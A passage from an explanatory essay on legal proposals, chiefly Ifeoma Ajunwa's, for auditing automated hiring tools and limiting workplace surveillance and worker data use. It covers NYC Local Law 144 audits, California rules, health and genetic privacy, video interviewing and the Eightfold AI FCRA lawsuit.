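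Ajunwa would deal with this through the Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC now plans to rescind. The Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is valid:

- Criterion validity means that the results predict job performance or correlate significantly with it.
- Content validity means that the procedure represents the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that the procedure measures a characteristic that is important for doing the job well.

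Ajunwa describes all three validity standards as aiming at a causal link with performance, but the wording on criterion validity requires only a correlation. An employer whose best workers happened to have played lacrosse might therefore satisfy it. Her 2023 proposal is stricter because every variable would have to meet all three standards, and lacrosse experience would fail for most jobs because the work doesn't involve playing lacrosse.

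She would also have unions bargain over which data hiring software may use, what else employers may do with the data, and whether a rejected applicant's profile can be used when they apply for another job. Unions could help analyze what a job involves, and therefore which criteria are relevant to it. Ajunwa concedes that unions usually concentrate on people who already have jobs, and that their leaders may lack the necessary technical knowledge. Bargaining would also do little for people applying to workplaces without a union.

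### The HireVue audit

When Ajunwa wrote the 2021 article, she had one prominent outside audit to examine, that of HireVue, which sells software that scores recorded video interviews. In 2019 a privacy group complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue denied wrongdoing but stopped scoring facial expressions and commissioned the audit from a firm called ORCAA. It announced the audit in January 2021.

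ORCAA's audit covered only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. It left out the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict performance at a particular company, where the software is most likely to copy that company's past preferences. ORCAA wrote that the use it had audited was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business. Ajunwa concluded that the audit would be "practically insignificant" if ready-made assessments were only a small part of that business. She wanted figures on how each demographic group fared under each common use of the software.

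The audit identified two matters for further investigation, the scoring of different accents and of answers of different lengths. Ajunwa was glad that HireVue had volunteered for the audit, but thought it showed the need for common standards and perhaps for audits by a government agency.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The bill Ajunwa discussed in 2021 would have banned the sale of unaudited tools and required audits to check tools against the city's whole employment discrimination law, which covers age, disability and caregiver status. The final law requires figures only for race and sex. Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), found that industry lobbying had helped narrow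 it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues compiled the results of every published audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was less than four-fifths of the comparison group's. The 53% figure makes the disparities look worse than they are, because one report can contain dozens of ratios, and ratios for small groups are erratic. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the 386 ratios in their smaller sample were above 0.8.

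Missing data make both results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. If 50 of 100 women advance and another 50 applicants do not state their sex, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure would be 28%. This is good evidence for Ajunwa's compulsory tear-off sheet, which would remove most of the uncertainty.

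The audits have other faults that better demographic data would not fix. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Some auditors used invented test data, in at least one case with randomly generated scores. For tools that score applicants, the law requires auditors to compare how often each group scores above the median, even if the employer uses a different cutoff. The audits also count only people the tool assessed, so they would leave out the women who gave up at the availability question.

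Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to pass the audit. It sets no minimum ratio and requires no action after a bad result. One auditor issued its own passing grades, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had given a failing one, although some of its audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Employers may have kept failing results private, but a certifier paid by employers would face the same pressures when awarding a Fair Automated Hiring Mark. Before the law took effect, Sloane and colleagues had warned that vague audit requirements could lead to "accountability-washing".

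Enforcement has also been weak. In a December 2025 audit, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called the responsible city agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Gerchick and colleagues recommend making employers register an audit with the agency before they use a tool, which is close to Ajunwa's proposal for certification by the EEOC.

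### California's rules on testing and records

California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 1, 2025, give employers a reason to audit but do not require it. According to Data Protection Report's *California’s anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025), evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, as are the quality of the tests, how recent they are and how the employer responded to the results. The rules are milder than Ajunwa's proposal to presume intent from a willful failure to audit, but they also give careful employers an advantage in court.

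California's rules also require employers to keep records for four years instead of two. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that this includes data from automated systems. Employers have to keep the data a system used or produced, as well as the data used to customize it for them. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, report that an earlier draft would also have covered all the data used to train the model and required vendors to keep records, but the state dropped both requirements.

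It is unclear whether California employers must keep abandoned application forms. Waddell and colleagues note that the definition of an automated system, read literally, covers even a fixed questionnaire on a computer. A form that blocks anyone without unlimited availability might therefore count as an automated system, and the employer might have to keep any record of whom it blocked.

### Cost, privacy and correcting the results

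Ajunwa expects most opposition to concern cost. She replies that anti-discrimination law exists to protect equal opportunity, not to maximize profits. She also argues that audits merely spell out a duty of care employers already have, but this will persuade only people who accept that duty. Finally, she says self-audits should add no cost if the software already keeps the right data. This is too optimistic, since somebody still has to analyze the data, and it does not cover the outside audits she came to consider essential.

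Some New York employers stopped using automated tools even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Ajunwa takes no position on whether employers should automate, so she need not count this as a failure. But applicants benefit only if the human recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to audit those recruiters.

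Ajunwa answers the privacy objection by proposing to hide the demographic data at first, delete it later, and use anonymous, aggregated data for audits. Auditors could calculate selection rates from aggregated data, but they could not trace a rejected candidate who later excelled elsewhere, even though she expects such tracing to be one of the benefits of internal audits. Choosing when to delete the data is also difficult, because early deletion protects applicants' privacy but could destroy the evidence they need to sue.

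An audit that finds a racial gap raises the question of whether the employer may legally correct the algorithm. Joshua Kroll and colleagues suggested that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters' exam case, may prevent an employer from correcting an algorithm in response to its racial impact. Kim replies that *Ricci* was narrow because New Haven had acted against identifiable people on the basis of race. On Kim's reading, an employer may still revise an algorithm for future use to remove bias.

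On Kim's reading, an employer could safely drop the unlimited-availability question for future applicants, since the new form would treat women and men alike. Rescoring current applicants so that more women advance would be much closer to what New Haven did. Retraining a model until every group has the same selection rate is harder to classify, because it changes the tool only for future applicants but aims at a result defined by group. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* adds that developers who use such tests as a target may learn to game them. Kim's reply therefore works best when an audit leads an employer to remove a bad criterion, and an employer takes a greater risk if it adjusts its model to reach a particular racial balance.

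## What limits would apply to watching workers and using their data?

Ajunwa's proposals for current workers mostly restrict what data employers may collect, whereas her hiring proposals would make employers keep more data about applicants so that somebody can check it for bias. *Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017) starts from the view that workers should not have to trade their privacy for a job.

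### Three possible laws

Cost used to limit how closely an employer could watch its workers. Henry Ford timed his workers with a stopwatch and sent investigators to their homes, but the investigators could not be everywhere at once. A phone app can follow a worker day and night for very little money. Ajunwa and her co-authors consider three federal laws in response:

- A general privacy law, like the European Union's, would protect everyone's personal data, at work and elsewhere.
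- An Employee Privacy Protection Act would confine monitoring to actual workplaces and actual work tasks.
- An Employee Health Information Privacy Act would protect health data that employers obtain through wellness programs and fitness trackers.

The general law would apply most widely, but the authors think it would do little for workers. Such laws tend to let a company collect data once it has given notice and obtained consent. Most American employees work at will, which means they can be dismissed for almost any reason, so they could lose their jobs for refusing consent. Few could work out what each monitoring device does. The authors call consent under these conditions "essentially ceremonial".

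A rule that employers may collect data only for work-related purposes would not help much either, because employers could describe almost anything as work-related. In January 2016, journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* found heat and motion sensors under their desks. Managers said the sensors would help save energy, but the devices also measured attendance. The newspaper removed them after an outcry, although nobody in the public debate suggested that it had broken the law.

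This is a little unfair to the European model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent is only one of several grounds for processing data, and European regulators doubt that employees can give it freely. Gaps in recent American laws are a better argument for a statute specific to workers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), legal scholars Kim and Leavitt found that all but one of 19 recent state data protection laws exclude workers.

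Ajunwa and her coauthors call the Employee Privacy Protection Act "more promising" than a general law. Workers could not waive its protection, just as they cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage. The authors answer the possible objection that this violates freedom of contract by noting that undue influence invalidates a contract, but courts do not treat an ordinary job offer as undue influence. The comparison with the minimum wage is more persuasive, because that law deliberately overrides private agreements. When Ajunwa testified to Congress in 2020, she had dropped the general law and asked for both of the narrower ones.

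### Tracking after hours and at home

In 2015, a California woman sued her employer, Intermex Wire Transfer, alleging that it had fired her for deleting an app called Xora from her company iPhone. The app tracked her outside working hours, and she said her boss had admitted using it to check how fast she drove. She compared it to a prisoner's ankle monitor. The case settled in her favor, which Ajunwa attributes to California's worker protection laws.

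The Employee Privacy Protection Act would have let the company track her during her shift but not after it ended. Neither her consent nor the company's ownership of the phone would have changed that. Ajunwa and her co-authors say that employers can now read the data on devices they own whenever they like.

The act would do less to limit intense monitoring during a shift. According to The Regulatory Review, Amazon has patented a wristband that could track warehouse workers' movements and vibrate when they reach for the wrong item, although the company said it did not intend to use the technology to monitor its workers. The act would apparently allow the wristband, since it would monitor a work task in a workplace.

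Remote work is harder to classify because employees do it outside the employer's premises. If "workplace" means only those premises, the 2017 proposal would ban employers from even recording when remote employees log in. If it includes the home, a webcam could record the employee's family. Ajunwa described the act more loosely in 2020, saying it would "limit" surveillance outside the workplace and prohibit monitoring of off-duty employees. Employers could then perhaps record activity in work accounts during working hours, but a statute would have to say so. The statute would also need an enforcement agency and penalties, which neither description includes.

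The Stop Spying Bosses Act, first introduced by senators in 2023 and reintroduced in Congress in 2026, has some of these missing parts. The 2023 version would make employers disclose their surveillance, restrict the collection of data about off-duty workers, and create a Labor Department division to enforce the rules. Like the 2017 proposal, it addresses off-duty monitoring, but it relies more on disclosure, in which Ajunwa and her co-authors have little faith. The similarity does not show that their article influenced the bill.

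### Health and genetic data

Employers obtain health data partly through wellness programs, which help employees lose weight, stop smoking or get fit. In 2013, 99% of American firms with at least 200 workers offered one. Most programs are voluntary, but refusing can be expensive. Orion Energy Systems paid the full health insurance premium for employees who took part. The EEOC sued the company after an employee declined and had to pay her entire premium herself.

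Ajunwa and colleagues argue that existing law leaves much of this data unprotected. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers health plans and medical providers, but it is unclear whether it covers the companies that run wellness programs. Some of these companies can tell which prescription drugs employees use and when they stop filling prescriptions for birth control. Discrimination law also gives weak protection to some of the workers most likely to be targeted. Courts disagree about when obesity counts as a disability, and in 2017 employers in nine states could legally fire someone for smoking outside work.

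The Employee Health Information Privacy Act would extend health privacy law to any program or device connected with a person's job. It would restrict employers' and vendors' access to the data, forbid them to sell it without the employee's permission, and let employees ask to have their records destroyed when they leave.

The permission rule conflicts with the authors' argument. If employees cannot freely agree to a tracking app, they cannot freely agree to the sale of their fitness data either. Banning such sales altogether would fit the argument better.

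In 2017, Ajunwa and her coauthors relied on the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 to protect genetic data, since it generally forbids employers to collect it. A House bill that year would have exempted wellness programs from this ban, but it did not pass. In 2020, Ajunwa still listed genetic data from wellness programs among the information her proposed health privacy act would protect. She told Congress that Visa already offered employees genetic testing for the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Genetic test results can be unreliable. In one study, nine laboratories gave different answers to the same kind of test at least 18% of the time.

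The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) can be effective when an employer openly demands DNA. A federal court ordered one company to pay $2.2 million to two employees after it demanded their DNA to find out who had left feces in the workplace. Ajunwa wants Congress to add a disparate-impact claim, which GINA lacks. Such a claim could help workers whose employer never tested their DNA but rewarded a fitness score that people with an inherited condition could not reach. GINA required a commission to consider within six years whether to add this claim, but no commission existed by 2020.

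### Video interviews that read faces

Automated video interviews score applicants' words, speech and, in some systems, facial expressions. HireVue's software reportedly collected more than a million data points per minute of video and could give managers information about a candidate's truthfulness and confidence. In 2020, Ajunwa warned Congress that many such systems are trained mainly on white men's faces and voices, so they might misread everyone else. She first called for a ban in her 2023 testimony to the EEOC.

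The title of a 2021 article, *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology*, reflects the reasoning behind the ban. Nineteenth-century phrenologists claimed to read people's character from the shape of their skulls, and their theories made racism look scientific. Ajunwa sees a similar danger in software that infers a person's fitness for a job from their face. More varied training data might help the software recognize expressions, but it would not show that those expressions predict how well someone will do the job.

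The comparison with phrenology is strongest for claims about honesty or suitability for a job. Facial expressions carry some information about emotion, which skull shape does not, but an employer still has to show that the emotion matters to the work. A ban on reading faces would still allow speech analysis, though Ajunwa worries that software might misread tone of voice too. HireVue had dropped facial scoring by 2021, so the ban would have changed little about its later products.

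### Seeing and correcting a vendor's profile

Ajunwa also warned that video interviews let vendors build detailed profiles linked to applicants' names. She looked to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) as a way to give applicants access to these profiles. The act gives people rights over reports compiled about them for credit, insurance or employment. If a vendor's profile is a "consumer report" under the FCRA, an employer needs the applicant's written permission to obtain it and has to provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can dispute errors, which the company that compiled the report then has to investigate.

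Suppose a vendor confuses a job applicant with someone of the same name and adds that person's four-year employment gap to her profile. Under the FCRA, she could see the mistake and have it corrected. The law would help her less if the damaging information were accurate, for example that she had never played lacrosse. It is also unclear how she would dispute a low score, since no one can check a prediction about her future performance in advance.

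A lawsuit against Eightfold AI is testing whether the FCRA applies to this kind of software. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) in a California state court on January 20. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) explains that Eightfold's platform combines applicants' résumés with data from other sources and gives each applicant a "match score", and that a person might never review those with low scores. The plaintiffs allege that the data include social media profiles, location and online activity, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

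The plaintiffs have to prove only that Eightfold compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that its software is biased. According to the National Law Review, statutory damages are $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation. If Eightfold committed one willful violation for each of 100,000 applicants, it would owe $10 million to $100 million.

Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. This resembles a broader objection to Ajunwa's proposals for vendors, that toolmakers are not responsible for what customers do with their tools. Ajunwa's account of hiring platforms as self-interested brokers suggests a possible reply, since such platforms make some of the relevant choices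 themselves.

The strength of Eightfold's defense depends largely on where its data come from. The company says it uses only data that candidates intentionally share or that its customers provide, which would make it look more like a software supplier. But if it also gathers information from elsewhere and sells employers an assessment based on it, it looks much more like the agencies the FCRA regulates.

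The case has since moved to federal court in Northern California. As of October 1, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as undecided.

### Paying workers for their data

Access to a profile does not give workers any share of the money their data earn. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) argues that employers coercively collect data from workers and use them to automate their jobs. She calls these data "captured capital". In one of her examples, a studio sent a film extra to a trailer for a body scan after a few days' work. Cameras recorded her posing and looking scared and surprised, and nobody told her whether or how the studio would use the digital copy.

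Ajunwa describes her subject as workers' property rights in their data, but only one of her three proposals treats data much like ordinary property. It would have workers license their data to companies, preferably through a union. Her model is a January 2024 agreement between the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Replica Studios, an AI voice company. The agreement sets minimum pay, requires consent and lets performers refuse to have their copied voices used in new projects. But most workers do not have a union that could negotiate such terms.

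Another proposal treats data as a stake in the company. Workers at each firm would elect a data council to bargain over what the firm collects and how it uses the data. This avoids deciding who owns each piece of data, which would be difficult because much of the data's value comes from combining many people's records. Ajunwa concedes that council members might lack technical knowledge and accept quick payments without understanding the long-term consequences.

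Ajunwa's most ambitious proposal is a guaranteed income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, would ask its member countries to tax companies that plan to automate, and the money would go into an international fund. Ajunwa acknowledges that political support would be hard to find. The fund would also need a way to tell which job losses AI had caused. Connecticut has begun collecting some of this information. Since October 1, 2026, employers carrying out mass layoffs there have had to tell the state whether AI or other technology contributed, Mills reports.

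Dubal (2025), in *Data Laws at Work*, would ban some uses of workers' data. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, compares the two essays. Dubal argues that even Europe's rules give workers too little power, because workers can seldom understand or challenge a system that evaluates them in relation to everyone else. Dubal wants mandatory disclosure, impact assessments and independent audits, and would bar algorithms from deciding pay, discipline and dismissal.

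A warehouse might record how its staff pick items, use the data to decide whom to fire, and later train a robot on the same data. Dubal's bans would protect workers from the automated firings but would not give them a share of the savings from the robot. Ajunwa's licensing scheme could pay them for the use of their data to train the robot, but the employer could still use the data to fire them unless the license forbade it.

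The Jotwell review concludes that prohibitions and property rights should both have a larger role, although it argues that all three of Ajunwa's proposals face practical obstacles. A comment under the review, evidently by Ajunwa, gives a simpler version of the essay's central argument, that workers should share in the profits when companies use their data to automate the workplace.

### A review of *The Quantified Worker*

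Ajunwa introduced the idea of captured capital in *The Quantified Worker*, which also calls for a workers' "Bill of Rights". Kumar (2024), in *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, praises the book's history of race and workplace surveillance, which draws on archives, statutes and lawsuits. Kumar also finds it refreshing that Ajunwa asks how data could empower workers and does not oppose large-scale data collection as such.

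Kumar mainly doubts whether governments and employers have the political will to adopt Ajunwa's proposals, since other scholars have shown that both infringe on privacy in the name of security and prosperity. The criticism is fair for the surveillance proposals in particular, because Congress has passed neither of the two worker privacy acts that Ajunwa recommended in 2020.

Kumar also contrasts the book with research that judges the technology differently. Ajunwa considers microchips implanted in workers' bodies more dangerous than wearable devices, whereas Karen Levy, who studies the surveillance of truck drivers, regards almost all AI technology at work as dangerous. Ajunwa also argues that managers can control workers without being present by making everyone match the fastest colleague. Graham Sewell and James Barker argue that workers can also use mutual monitoring to hold their superiors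 accountable.
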